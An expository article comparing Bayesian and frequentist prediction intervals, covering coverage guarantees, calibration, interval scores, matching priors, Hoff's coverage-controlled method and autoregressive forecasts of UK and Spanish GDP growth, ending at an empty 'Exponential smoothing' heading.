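# Bayesian and frequentist prediction intervals: how their calibration differs and why fair comparison is hard

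## What each kind of interval promises

A prediction interval is a range of values that a forecaster computes from past data and expects to contain a future observation with a stated probability, often 95%. Retailers use these intervals to plan stock, laboratories use them to decide which blood-test results count as normal, and public health agencies publish them with forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions. Frequentist statisticians define probability as a long-run rate over repeated samples, while Bayesian statisticians use it to describe how uncertain a person is, given the data and what that person assumed beforehand. A frequentist and a Bayesian can therefore mean different things by a "95%" interval, and the share of their intervals that contain the outcome can also differ.

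The Bayesian version is older. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2020) traces it to a memoir Laplace wrote in 1774. R. A. Fisher derived an interval for a new observation from a normal sample in 1935. The name "prediction interval" seems to date from a 1953 paper by Proschan, who wanted to keep "confidence interval" for population parameters.

### A parameter and a future value

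A shop that sells about 100 units of a product a month illustrates Proschan's distinction. Suppose monthly sales vary around a fixed mean μ with a standard deviation of 10 units, and the manager knows the standard deviation but not μ. The mean is a parameter, a number that describes the process and that nobody observes. Next month's sales are a future observation, which the manager will see in a few weeks.

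Suppose the manager has n months of records. The 95% confidence interval for μ is the average of those records plus or minus 1.96 × 10/√n. If 25 months average 100 units, the interval is 96.1 to 103.9. With 100 months and the same average, it is 98.0 to 102.0. The interval keeps shrinking towards a single point as n grows, because the variance of the average, 100/n, goes to zero.

Next month's sales will differ from the average of the records for two reasons. The average is not exactly μ, which contributes a variance of 100/n, and the month itself will depart from μ, which contributes a variance of 100 regardless of n. The 95% prediction interval therefore extends 1.96 × 10 × √(1 + 1/n) on either side of the average. It runs from 80.0 to 120.0 with 25 months of records and from 80.3 to 119.7 with 100, and it will always extend more than 19.6 units on either side, however many records there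 are. A manager who mistook the interval for μ, 96.1 to 103.9, for a prediction interval would find next month's sales inside it only about 30% of the time.

Bayesians also distinguish between intervals for a parameter, called credible intervals, and intervals for a future observation, called posterior predictive intervals.

### The frequentist guarantee

Write X for the data before anyone has seen them, Y for the future value, C(X) for the interval that a method produces from the data, and θ for the unknown parameters. The nominal level, the probability printed on the interval, is 1 − α, so that α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The frequentist requirement is

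P(Y ∈ C(X) | θ) = 1 − α, for every value of θ.

The equation means that if the parameters stayed fixed and the whole history were rerun many times (25 months of records and then the month after), with a new interval computed each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the value for the month after. The left-hand side of the equation is the method's coverage at θ. It must be 95% whether μ is 50 or 400, because the manager does not know μ. Tian and colleagues call a method exact if the equation holds, conservative if the coverage is at least 1 − α, and asymptotically correct if the coverage only approaches 1 − α as the sample grows. Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, require coverage of at least 1 − α for every probability distribution in some class, which may be far wider than a family with a few parameters.

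The 95% guarantee applies to the method's average coverage over all possible sales records, not to the manager's particular interval. If her 25 months of records average 4 units above the true mean, the interval has a 93.7% chance of containing next month's sales. If they average exactly the true mean, the chance is 95.4%. She has no way of knowing how close her records' average is to the true mean.

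A plug-in interval, a common shortcut, loses the guarantee because it treats estimated parameters as if they were the true ones. In the shop, this means dropping the 1/n term and always going 19.6 units either side of the average. Coverage then falls from 95% to 92.6% with five months of records and to 93.8% with ten. The shortfall halves when the data double, which is consistent with Tian and colleagues' report that, under regularity conditions, the coverage error of plug-in intervals is of order 1/n.

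For the shop, a one-line formula corrects the interval. Most models have no such formula, but the forecaster can use the parametric bootstrap, which means simulating new datasets from the fitted model and refitting the model to each, to see how much the estimates vary. In Beran's version, she also simulates a future value for each dataset and notes its percentile under the refitted model. If ignoring estimation error did no harm, 97.5% of the simulated values would fall below the refitted 97.5th percentile. Typically fewer do. If she has to go up to the 98.4th percentile to cover 97.5% of them, she takes the 98.4th percentile of her original fit as the upper limit. This reduces the coverage error to order 1/n². A more obvious use of the same simulations, averaging the predictive distributions of all the refitted models, leaves the error at order 1/n, no better than the plug-in rate.

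### The Bayesian guarantee

A Bayesian starts from a prior, π(θ), a probability distribution for the unknown parameters before the data are in. Bayes' rule combines it with the observed data x to give the posterior, π(θ | x), which is proportional to f(x | θ) π(θ), where f is the model's probability for data given the parameters. The forecast is then the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y | x) = ∫ f(y | θ) π(θ | x) dθ.

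The first factor is the distribution that next month's sales would have if θ were known, and it includes the month-to-month variation that no amount of data removes. The second factor, the posterior, weights each possible θ by how well it fits the sales records and how plausible it was under the prior. The integral averages the first factor over these weights, so uncertainty about θ widens the forecast. If the posterior were a single spike at the estimated value, the integral would equal the plug-in forecast. This form of the integral assumes that past sales provide no further information about next month once θ is known. In a time series where next month's sales depend directly on last month's, the first factor also depends on x.

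In practice a computer draws a value of θ from the posterior, draws a month's sales from the model at that θ, and repeats this some thousands of times. The forecaster reads off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, or else takes the shortest range that holds 95% of the draws. Either way the interval satisfies

P(Y ∈ C(x) | X = x) = 1 − α, under the model and the prior.

Here the dataset is fixed at the one the manager has, and other records she might have had do not matter. The parameters no longer appear because the integral has averaged over them. Frequentists instead hold θ fixed and average over datasets.

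### Coverage averaged over the prior

It is possible to work out what the Bayesian condition implies about coverage. Let c(θ) be the coverage of the Bayesian interval at a particular θ, in the frequentist sense, and average it over the prior:

∫ c(θ) π(θ) dθ = ∫∫ P(Y ∈ C(x) | θ) f(x | θ) π(θ) dx dθ.

By Bayes' rule, f(x | θ) π(θ) equals π(θ | x) m(x), where m(x) is the overall probability of the dataset x under the model and prior together. Substitute this, and do the integral over θ first:

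= ∫ ( ∫ P(Y ∈ C(x) | θ) π(θ | x) dθ ) m(x) dx = ∫ (1 − α) m(x) dx = 1 − α.

The bracket in the middle is the interval's posterior predictive probability, which equals 1 − α for every x because the forecaster built the interval that way. *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, a statistics note from particle physics, proves the same theorem for credible intervals, also by swapping the order of averaging.

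So if a thousand shops had mean sales drawn from the manager's prior, and she made one 95% interval for each, she could expect about 950 of the intervals to contain the next month's figure. The derivation doesn't fix the coverage at any one μ. Coverage can be above 95% for shops near the centre of the prior and well below 95% for shops in its tails. Wasserman (2011), in *Frasian Inference*, gives an extreme case, with two observations from a process whose true mean lies five prior standard deviations from the prior's centre. The Bayesian interval is short and lacks frequentist validity. The particle physics note gives a milder example, for an upper limit on a signal rate with a nominal level of 90%. With a flat prior, coverage stayed above 90% across the plotted range of true rates, but with a prior proportional to one over the square root of the rate, it fell as low as about 87%.

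How useful the average guarantee is depends on where the prior came from. Suppose a retail chain forecasts sales for hundreds of shops, using a prior that matches how mean sales vary among them. If the rest of the model is also right, about 95% of its 95% intervals across the chain will contain the actual sales. For an owner with one shop and a guessed prior, the 95% is an average over hypothetical shops drawn from that prior.

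### Forecasters who expect to be calibrated

A Bayesian who makes a sequence of forecasts can also compare past intervals with what happened. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a weather forecaster who each day issues a 75% interval for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver and learns each result before making the next forecast. The forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, 75% of the intervals contain the temperature. This definition doesn't require repeated trials under constant conditions, so it applies to both weather and sales forecasts.

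Dawid's forecaster is coherent, meaning that his probabilities obey the laws of probability, so nobody could offer him a set of bets that he thinks fair but is certain to lose on. Suppose we score each day 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, then subtract 0.75, his probability of a hit. The result has an expected value of zero under his own probabilities, given everything he knows the evening before. Dawid proved that the average of these results must then go to zero with probability one. The same holds for Mondays alone, for days after rain, or for any other infinite selection of days made on information available beforehand.

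This probability is the forecaster's own, so a coherent forecaster is certain that he will turn out calibrated, whatever his model and however bad his record so far. Dawid thought this destructive for the theory of coherence. Real forecasters do turn out miscalibrated, and a theory of rational belief should not assign that possibility a probability of zero. He advised forecasters to treat their own distributions as tentatively as they would an external forecasting system, and to modify or replace them when misses accumulate, although he conceded that doing so is incoherent. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the paper, accepted the theorem but did not share Dawid's alarm. He argued that coherence is a weak requirement, which even a person certain of rain on every odd-numbered day can meet, and that no finite run of misses contradicts a claim about an infinite limit.

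Dawid identified a case in which the forecaster's confidence is justified. If the model includes the process that produces the data, and the prior rules out none of its parameter values, then under weak conditions the posterior concentrates around the true values as data accumulate, and the forecasts actually become calibrated. Because this result requires a long record and a correct model, it offers little to a shop with six months of sales.

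### Whether the two schools answer different questions

Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, argue that Bayesians and frequentists "answer different questions", and that confusion comes from treating the questions as the same. The Bayesian interval concerns the next value given this dataset, while the frequentist interval concerns how an algorithm performs across many datasets. Their frequentist example is conformal prediction, which requires only that the order of the observations carries no information. They note that subjective Bayesian statements are optimal according to decision theory but can't be refuted, whereas frequentist statements can be checked, at least in principle. They find the Bayesian argument more persuasive when an expert has chosen the prior carefully. But that argument usually relies on the strict assumption that the model is right, and they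 prefer the frequentist interval when the goal is calibration on average under weaker assumptions. They recommend reporting both.

The objection is that users need to know how often an interval fails, whichever question its maker meant it to answer. Don Fraser called it "misrepresentation" to attach a probability to a statement that may not hold at close to that rate. Wasserman, discussing Fraser's essay, agreed completely that users of Bayesian methods are obliged to study their frequentist properties. Deliu and Liseo add that this matters most in regulated work such as drug trials, where the US Food and Drug Administration expects explicit control of error rates even for Bayesian designs.

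The objection seems right but incomplete. Two intervals from the same data can differ because they answer different questions, but a manager who relies on a "95%" label to order stock loses money as often as the intervals actually miss. Fong and Holmes themselves warn that poor calibration undermines trust in Bayesian models as an aid to decisions. Still, the frequentist guarantee may not be all the manager needs, because it averages over records she never had.

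### Counting the misses, and what they cost

Checking a method means counting how often its intervals contain the outcome and comparing that coverage with the nominal level. Anyone reporting coverage needs to say what the count runs over: simulated datasets at one parameter value, many shops in one month, or one shop over many months. The width of the intervals matters too, because useless intervals can have the right coverage. A forecaster who predicts "between zero and a million units" in nineteen months out of twenty, and gives a range that is sure to miss in the twentieth, has 95% coverage.

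The interval score puts the two together. For an interval from l to u and an outcome y, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give it as

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval),

where the distance is zero if y falls inside, and lower scores are better. At the 95% level 2/α is 40. An interval from 80 to 120 scores 40 when sales are 110, and 40 + 40 × 5 = 240 when sales are 125. A rival who quoted 70 to 130 would score 60 both times.

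The factor 2/α ensures that forecasters get their best expected score by quoting the percentiles they actually believe, a property statisticians call propriety. Suppose a forecaster raises u by a small amount d. The width always grows by d, and the penalty falls by (2/α) × d whenever the outcome lies above u. These changes balance in expectation when the probability of an outcome above u is exactly α/2, which at the 95% level puts u at the 97.5th percentile. The same reasoning applies to l at the other end. A proper score can still disagree with coverage, since a narrow interval that often misses by a little can beat a wide one that rarely misses. For forecasts with several intervals, the weighted interval score averages the interval scores at the different levels, each with weight α/2, together with half the absolute error of the median.

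## Normal data, where the two intervals can agree exactly

The shop manager knew that the standard deviation of her monthly sales was 10 units, but most forecasters have to estimate it from the same few records they use to estimate the mean. If the data are normal, there is still an exact frequentist prediction interval, and a Bayesian who uses one particular prior gets the same interval.

### The frequentist interval

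Suppose sales x₁, …, xₙ in the n recorded months and sales Y in the next month are independent draws from a normal distribution whose mean μ and standard deviation σ are unknown. The recorded sales have average x̄ and standard deviation s, where s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/(n − 1).

The forecast error Y − x̄ has mean zero, because Y and x̄ both have mean μ. Its variance is σ² + σ²/n, so

Z = (Y − x̄) / (σ√(1 + 1/n))

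has a standard normal distribution. The manager cannot compute Z without σ, so she puts s in its place:

T = (Y − x̄) / (s√(1 + 1/n)) = Z / (s/σ).

In a normal sample, (n − 1)s²/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and s is independent of both x̄ and Y. T is therefore a standard normal variable divided by the square root of an independent chi-squared variable over its degrees of freedom, which is the definition of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Both unknown parameters have dropped out. Statisticians call such a quantity a pivot, and Tian and colleagues show that inverting any continuous pivot produces an exact interval. Here, if t* is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution, T lies between −t* and t* with probability 95% whatever μ and σ are. Solving for Y gives

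x̄ ± t* s√(1 + 1/n).

Suppose the manager has five months of records: 86, 98, 100, 102 and 114 units. Then x̄ = 100, s = 10 and t* = 2.776, so the half-width is 2.776 × √1.2 × s = 3.04s, and the interval runs from 69.6 to 130.4. The plug-in interval, 1.96s either side of the average, runs from 80.4 to 119.6. It contains Y only 85% of the time, because it requires |T| to be below 1.96/√1.2 = 1.79. Most of the shortfall comes from treating s as if it were σ, since multiplying the plug-in half-width by √1.2 but keeping 1.96 raises coverage only to 88%. With 25 months of records, the plug-in interval's coverage is about 93%.

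### The prior that gives the same interval

Now take the prior p(μ, σ) ∝ 1/σ, which is flat in μ and in the logarithm of σ. The likelihood of the records is proportional to

σ⁻ⁿ exp{−[(n − 1)s² + n(μ − x̄)²] / 2σ²}.

To get the posterior predictive density of y, multiply this by the prior, 1/σ, and by the density of y given the parameters, which is proportional to σ⁻¹ exp{−(y − μ)²/2σ²}. Then integrate over μ and σ. Completing the square in μ gives

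n(μ − x̄)² + (y − μ)² = (n + 1)(μ − μ₀)² + (y − x̄)²/(1 + 1/n),

where μ₀ is the average of all n + 1 values. Integrating over μ removes the first term on the right and contributes a factor of σ. That leaves

∫ σ⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ exp(−A/2σ²) dσ, with A = (n − 1)s² + (y − x̄)²/(1 + 1/n).

Substituting u = A/σ² shows that the integral is proportional to A to the power −n/2. Dividing A by the constant (n − 1)s² then gives

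p(y | x) ∝ [1 + T²/(n − 1)]^(−n/2),

which is the t density with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The central 95% of this distribution is x̄ ± t* s√(1 + 1/n), the frequentist interval.

T has the same distribution whether one fixes the parameters, as frequentists do, or the data, as Bayesians do. The previous section's result about coverage averaged over the prior doesn't explain this agreement, because the prior 1/σ has an infinite integral and so isn't a probability distribution. That result also concerns only average coverage, whereas here coverage is 95% at every μ and σ.

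Exact agreement depends on the power of σ in the prior. Jeffreys' prior, a standard default, is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish nearby parameter values. For a normal sample with both parameters unknown, it is 1/σ². The same integration then gives a t distribution with n degrees of freedom and a smaller scale. With five records, the half-width falls to 2.52s and coverage to 91.7%. A prior flat in σ makes the interval too wide, with a half-width of 4.03s and coverage of 97.9%.

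### An informative prior

Bayesian and frequentist prediction intervals differ once the prior is informative. In the simplest case, σ = 1 is known, there is a single observation x, and the prior is μ ~ N(0, 1). The observation and the prior each have variance 1, so they get equal weight, and the posterior for μ is N(x/2, 1/2). The next value varies around μ with variance 1, so its posterior predictive distribution is N(x/2, 3/2). The 95% interval is x/2 ± 1.96√1.5, or x/2 ± 2.40.

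To compute coverage, we fix μ and let both X and Y vary. The error Y − X/2 has mean μ − μ/2 = μ/2 and variance 1 + 1/4 = 1.25, and the interval contains Y when the error lies between −2.40 and 2.40. At μ = 0, the error has mean 0, so both limits are 2.15 standard deviations from the mean and coverage is 97%. At μ = 4, the error has mean 2, so the upper limit is only 0.36 standard deviations above the mean and coverage is 64%.

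With a flat prior, the posterior predictive distribution is N(x, 2) and the interval is x ± 1.96√2, or x ± 2.77. The error Y − X has distribution N(0, 2) at every μ, so coverage is always 95%. The informative prior shortens the interval by 13%. The interval score, where lower is better, puts a value on the trade:

| True μ | Coverage, prior N(0, 1) | Expected score, prior N(0, 1) | Coverage, flat prior | Expected score, flat prior |
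|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 5.3 | 95% | 6.6 |
| 1 | 95% | 5.7 | 95% | 6.6 |
| 2 | 89% | 7.1 | 95% | 6.6 |
| 3 | 79% | 10.1 | 95% | 6.6 |
| 4 | 64% | 15.8 | 95% | 6.6 |
| Average over the prior | 95% | 5.7 | 95% | 6.6 |

When μ is drawn from N(0, 1), the variance of Y − X/2 rises by 1/4 to 1.5, which is the variance the Bayesian used, and this explains the averages in the last row. The Bayesian interval's coverage drops below 95% once μ is about one prior standard deviation from zero, but because the interval is shorter, it keeps the better score until μ is about 1.75 standard deviations away. If the prior is right, μ falls farther out than that about 8% of the time, but if the prior is centred in the wrong place, μ could always be that far out.

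The prior has less influence when there are more data. With 25 observations instead of one, coverage at μ = 4 is 94.8%, but Y lands above the interval more often (3.5% of the time) than below it (1.7%).

### Matching priors beyond the normal case

Datta, Ghosh and colleagues (2000), in *Bayesian prediction with approximate frequentist validity*, worked out how a prior affects coverage in general. Their result concerns independent observations from one smooth parametric family, whose range of possible values must not depend on the parameters. Let q be the upper limit that Y exceeds with posterior predictive probability α. With a single parameter θ, the frequentist probability that Y exceeds q is

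P(Y > q | θ) = α − B/n + o(1/n), where B = (1/π) × d/dθ [D π/g].

Here π is the prior, g is the Fisher information in one observation, and D is the rate at which the probability of exceeding the true limit changes with θ when the limit is held fixed. The term o(1/n) is a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/n. So with any smooth positive prior, coverage approaches the right level as n grows, with an error of order 1/n. A prior that makes B zero removes the leading part of that error.

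For a normal mean with σ = 1, D is the normal density at the limit and g is 1. Neither depends on θ, so a flat prior makes B zero. For the prior N(0, 1), B is −θ times the density, and the density at the 97.5th percentile is 0.058. With θ = 4 and n = 25, the formula gives a probability of 2.5% + 0.058 × 4/25 = 3.4% that Y will exceed the upper limit, close to the exact 3.5%. The error at the lower limit has the opposite sign, and the two errors nearly cancel. This is an example of another finding by Datta and colleagues, that even with a given prior it may be possible to choose an interval whose Bayesian and frequentist probabilities match to this order.

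Solving B = 0 usually gives a different prior for each α, so a prior that corrects the 95% limit may not correct the 80% limit. Datta and colleagues proved that, with one parameter, only Jeffreys' prior can work at every level, though it doesn't always. Their counterexample is a normal distribution whose mean and variance both equal θ, for which no prior works at every level.

Jeffreys' prior loses this role when there are several parameters, as the normal sample already showed. Sweeting (2008), in *On predictive probability matching priors*, proved that at most one prior can match one-sided limits at every level. For a normal sample with unknown mean and variance, that prior is 1/σ. The same prior works for every location-scale family, where the parameters only shift and stretch a fixed shape. Matching in these models is exact at any sample size because the shifts and stretches form a group,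 and 1/σ is the right Haar prior for that group. Priors that match at every level seem to be rare outside models with such a structure, and Sweeting could not construct a two-parameter example. Whether one exists also depends on the kind of interval. For the model with mean and variance both equal to θ, there is a prior that matches at every level for regions of highest predictive density, but it isn't Jeffreys'.

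Where perfect matching is impossible, a forecaster can still look for the prior that comes closest. In *The predictive discrepancy*, Sweeting and Jewson (2026) score a prior by the root mean square, over all levels, of the leading error in the predictive distribution. With one parameter and equal weight on all levels, Jeffreys' prior minimises this score. With several parameters, the best prior usually depends on the data, and they concede that the result may then lack a strict Bayesian interpretation. For the model with mean and variance both equal to θ, they bound the leading coverage error at n = 50 by about half a percentage point for Jeffreys' prior and by 8.5 points for a rival proportional to θ², and conclude that the rival would be very poorly calibrated. However, the bounds are loose. Evaluating B directly gives worst cases of about 0.2 and 2 points for a one-sided limit, so the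 rival is about ten times worse but not disastrous.

### When the plug-in forecast wins

Coverage is only one way to judge a predictive distribution. In *Predictive Inference, Rare Events and Hierarchical Models*, Smith (1997) studied rare events, such as very large insurance claims and a suspiciously fast women's 3,000-metre record. The forecast in these cases is the small probability that a future value exceeds a high threshold z. His main example has n observations from an exponential distribution with an unknown rate. If S is their sum, the plug-in estimate of the probability is exp(−nz/S), and the usual Bayesian estimate under Jeffreys' prior is (1 + z/S)⁻ⁿ.

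Smith compared the Bayesian and plug-in estimates on mean squared error. The leading terms, of order 1/n, are identical, so terms of order 1/n² determine which error is smaller. The Bayesian estimate has the smaller error when the true probability is above 0.18, and the plug-in does below that, including for rare events. With any prior in the usual gamma family, the plug-in still has the smaller error far enough into the tail.

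Changing the loss that the Bayesian minimises reverses the result. The usual estimate is the posterior mean of the probability p, which minimises expected squared error. Smith divided the squared error by pʳ, which gives more weight to errors when p is small. With r = 1 the estimate beats the plug-in for probabilities below about 0.09, and r = 2 is best in the extreme tail. He extended the comparison to a wide class of models that includes the normal and extreme-value distributions. In the most common case, the best r far into the tail is 2 for squared error, 1 for logarithmic loss and 0 for coverage. These general results rest on formal expansions, without rigorous proofs or precise regularity conditions.

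Of those values, r = 0 matters most for prediction intervals because it gives the usual Bayesian method. In the exponential example, its limits have exactly the right coverage for every n, and those from the improved estimates do not. With ten observations and a nominal 95% upper limit, the next value exceeds the usual Bayesian limit 5% of the time, the plug-in limit 7.3% of the time, and the r = 1 limit 10% of the time. The r = 1 limit's coverage is the furthest from 95%, even though the r = 1 estimate has the smallest squared error of the three at a tail probability of 5%, to the order of Smith's expansion.

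Smith also simulated the two models used in his applications, for which no exact result is available. The usual Bayesian method had the best coverage in the insurance model. In the athletics model, every method did badly at nominal exceedance rates of 1% and 0.1%.

### Exact coverage with an informative prior

A forecaster can use a prior to shorten the interval somewhat and still have coverage that holds at every μ, though the example with one observation seems to force a choice between the two. In *Bayes-optimal prediction with frequentist coverage control*, Hoff (2023) considers all regions with exactly 95% coverage at every parameter value and finds the one with the smallest expected size when the parameter is drawn from the prior.

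His method tests each candidate value y. In the example, let z = (x + y)/2. Because X and Y have the same mean, (X − Y)/√2 has a standard normal distribution given z, whatever μ is. Any rule that keeps y when this quantity falls in a set of probability 95% therefore has 95% coverage at every μ, even if the set changes with z. The flat-prior interval uses the set from −1.96 to 1.96 for every z. Hoff uses a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test between two hypotheses, to find a better set from the prior. Under the prior N(0, 1), the best set is an interval centred on 0.47z. When z is positive, this favours values of y smaller than x, so the prediction interval shifts towards the prior mean.

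Hoff plots this example at the 90% level. At 95%, the three methods give these intervals:

| Observed x | Posterior predictive, prior N(0, 1) | Flat prior | Hoff, prior N(0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.40 to 2.40 | −2.77 to 2.77 | −2.36 to 2.36 |
| 2 | −1.40 to 3.40 | −0.77 to 4.77 | −1.12 to 4.33 |
| 4 | −0.40 to 4.40 | 1.23 to 6.77 | −0.60 to 6.33 |

When the observation agrees with the prior, Hoff's interval is 15% shorter than the flat-prior interval. When x = 4, it is 25% longer, because it has to allow for the prior being wrong. If the prior is right, Hoff's interval has an average width of about 5.1, against 5.5 for the flat-prior interval and 4.8 for the posterior predictive interval. Requiring 95% coverage at every μ therefore loses somewhat more than a third of the reduction in width that the prior offers.

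Hoff's interval also doesn't have exactly 95% Bayesian probability for every dataset. Someone who believes the prior would give it a 94.6% chance of containing Y after seeing x = 0, and a 98.3% chance after seeing x = 4. The flat-prior interval is much further from 95%, with 97.6% at x = 0 and 74% at x = 4. So a forecaster with an informative prior still can't have both exactly 95% frequentist coverage and exactly 95% Bayesian probability, but the conflict is much milder than the first two columns suggest.

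The optimality result doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation, but it requires a complete sufficient statistic, a summary that contains all the information in the data about the parameters, with no redundancy. Many standard models have one, including normal regression, as do some of the nonparametric models behind conformal prediction. With discrete data, coverage of exactly 95% may be impossible. For a normal model with unknown variance, Hoff offers a simpler region that keeps exact coverage but is only approximately optimal.

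The gains can be modest. In a simulated regression with 100 observations and 75 explanatory variables, Hoff's 90% intervals were about 10% narrower on average than the standard ones when the coefficients were small and the prior was right. The advantage shrank as the coefficients grew. With a prior that had a quarter of the true variance, his intervals were still narrower for small coefficients but could be wider for large ones. Coverage was unaffected in either case.

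A wrong prior therefore makes the interval wider without changing its coverage, so the method is attractive when a prior is probably good but can't be verified. Hoff suggests using it for many related populations. A retail chain could estimate the prior for each shop from the records of all the others. Those records are independent of the shop's own sales, so the shop's interval would keep its 95% coverage even if the shop were nothing like the rest.

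## Autoregressive time series, where plug-in intervals are too narrow

The formulas for normal data assume that the months are independent, but a shop that has just had a good month will probably have another. The simplest model of such persistence is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1):

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ.

The shocks εₜ are independent normal draws with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If β₁ is between −1 and 1, the series can be stationary, meaning that its mean, μ = β₀/(1 − β₁), and its variance stay constant over time.

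### The plug-in interval and what it leaves out

Applying the equation h times, starting from the last recorded value yₙ, gives

Yₙ₊ₕ = μ + β₁ʰ(yₙ − μ) + εₙ₊ₕ + β₁εₙ₊ₕ₋₁ + … + β₁ʰ⁻¹εₙ₊₁.

The first two terms are the forecast. The others are future shocks, which have mean zero and a total variance of σ²vₕ², where

vₕ² = 1 + β₁² + β₁⁴ + … + β₁²⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾ = (1 − β₁²ʰ)/(1 − β₁²).

The 95% interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96σvₕ, where v₁ = 1. Suppose the shop's long-run mean is 100 units, σ is 10, β₁ is 0.7 and last month's sales were 120. The interval for next month is 114 ± 19.6, and two months ahead it is 109.8 ± 23.9. Last month's sales have little effect on the forecast ten months ahead, where the interval is 100.6 ± 27.4.

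In practice the forecaster estimates β₀ and β₁ by least squares and σ from the residuals. The plug-in interval built from these estimates accounts for future shocks but not for uncertainty about the coefficients, the noise variance or the choice of model.

An error in estimating β₁ shifts the forecast and, beyond one step ahead, also changes the interval's width. In short series, least squares tends to underestimate a positive β₁, on average by about (1 + 3β₁)/n. With 30 observations and a true β₁ of 0.9, the average estimate is about 0.78. The shocks accumulated over ten months have a standard deviation of 2.15σ if β₁ is 0.9, but 1.59σ if it is 0.78. A nominal 90% interval based on the smaller standard deviation would contain the outcome 78% of the time, even if the forecaster knew σ and centred the interval correctly.

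Uncertainty about σ matters for the same reason as in a small normal sample. Forecasters also usually choose a model from several candidates by its fit to the data, then proceed as if they had known it all along. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, considers this a larger problem than parameter uncertainty, though he thinks the latter could matter below about 50 observations, especially with many parameters and long horizons. As an example, he cites David Draper's review of ten econometric models that forecast the oil price from data up to 1980. None of their intervals contained the actual 1990 price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the overall predictive variance to uncertainty about the future given the chosen model, which is normally the only part that forecasters include.

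### Simulating from the posterior

Helske and Nyblom (2015), in *Improved Frequentist Prediction Intervals for Autoregressive Models by Simulation*, set out to repair the frequentist coverage of these intervals by Bayesian means. For one step ahead, they borrow the interval from ordinary regression, with last month's value as the predictor:

β̂₀ + β̂₁yₙ ± t* s √(1 + 1/n + (yₙ − ȳ)²/Σ(yₜ₋₁ − ȳ)²).

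Here ȳ is the average of the predictor values, and t* comes from the t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. The last term under the root widens the interval when the latest value is far from the average, because an error in β̂₁ then shifts the forecast more.

This interval has exactly the right coverage in a regression with fixed predictors, but not in an autoregression, because each month's outcome becomes the next month's predictor. It is still an exact posterior predictive interval under the prior 1/σ, the same prior that reproduced the frequentist interval for a normal sample. Helske and Nyblom checked its frequentist coverage at a nominal level of 90%, using 50,000 simulated series of 30 observations for each of several values of β₁. Coverage was slightly above 90% for negative β₁ and 89.4% at β₁ = 0.9, while the coverage of the plug-in intervals stayed below 88%.

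Beyond one step, the posterior predictive distribution has no known formula, so they simulate. For an AR(1), the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a value q from the chi-squared distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, and set σ² = (n − 2)s²/q.
2. Draw β₀ and β₁ from a normal distribution centred on the least-squares estimates, with the usual regression covariance matrix at that σ².
3. Compute the h-step forecast and its standard deviation, σvₕ, from the drawn parameters. Repeat all three steps N times.
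4. For a candidate limit b, work out the normal probability of an outcome below b under each draw, and average the N probabilities.
5. Find the b at which this average is 5% and the b at which it is 95%. These are the limits of the 90% interval.

Thompson and Miller's older Bayesian method (1986) simulates the future values themselves. Averaging probabilities instead is more accurate for the same effort because it removes the randomness of the simulated shocks. To use a different prior, the forecaster keeps the same draws but weights each one in step 4 by the ratio of the new prior's density to the old prior's.

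Helske and Nyblom tried four priors, wanting only "a good weighting scheme for the predictive distribution". The first was uniform in the coefficients and in log σ, which is the prior 1/σ again. The second was uniform but excluded non-stationary values. The third was a version of Jeffreys' prior, whose density for β₁, 1/(π√(1 − β₁²)), rises steeply near −1 and 1. The fourth was a reference prior by Berger and Yang, which also peaks at −1 and 1 but puts half its probability outside that range. With β₁ at −0.5, 0.5 or 0.7, all four gave almost the same coverage up to ten steps ahead, and all did better than the plug-in interval.

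The choice of prior matters more near a unit root, the case β₁ = 1. When β₁ = 1, shocks never fade, the series has no long-run mean, and vₕ² equals h, so the interval widens without limit as h grows. It is hard to distinguish β₁ = 0.9 from β₁ = 1 with thirty observations, yet the two values imply very different intervals ten steps ahead. Near a unit root, the least-squares estimate is also no longer close to normally distributed, so Bayesian and frequentist coverage no longer approximately match. At β₁ = 0.9, the reference prior gave coverage closest to 90%, but no one has extended it to models with more lags. In second-order models with slowly fading correlations, coverage was below 90% under every prior, though Jeffreys' prior did slightly better than the others. Plug-in intervals had very poor coverage in these models, especially at long horizons.

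### Two forecasts of economic growth

To see how the methods behave at realistic parameter values, Helske and Nyblom fitted AR(1) models to annual growth in gross domestic product in the United Kingdom and Spain from 1962 to 2001. The estimates of β₁ were 0.35 and 0.65. They then simulated from each fitted model to find the coverage that a nominal 90% interval would have if that model were true:

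| Fitted model | Years ahead | Plug-in | Uniform prior | Jeffreys' prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, β₁ = 0.35 | 1 | 88.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| UK, β₁ = 0.35 | 10 | 88.1% | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Spain, β₁ = 0.65 | 1 | 88.1% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Spain, β₁ = 0.65 | 10 | 85.0% | 89.2% | 89.5% |

With the uniform prior, the ten-year interval was 8% wider than the plug-in interval for the UK and 15% wider for Spain. Jeffreys' prior raised Spain's upper limit from 8.0% to 9.8% growth, although the two priors have nearly the same average coverage. Spain's first observation was far from the long-run mean, which gave large weights to draws with a high β₁. Helske and Nyblom preferred the uniform prior in this case.

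Growth in 2009 fell well below the 90% limits in both countries. The same models would have needed a 99.2% interval to include Spain's figure and a 99.8% interval to include the UK's. One miss in ten years is what we expect from a 90% interval, and ten outcomes are too few to measure coverage. But the size of the misses suggests that a financial crisis is not a typical shock from an AR(1) with normal errors, and adding parameter uncertainty to the interval does little to correct for that.

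### Exponential smoothing

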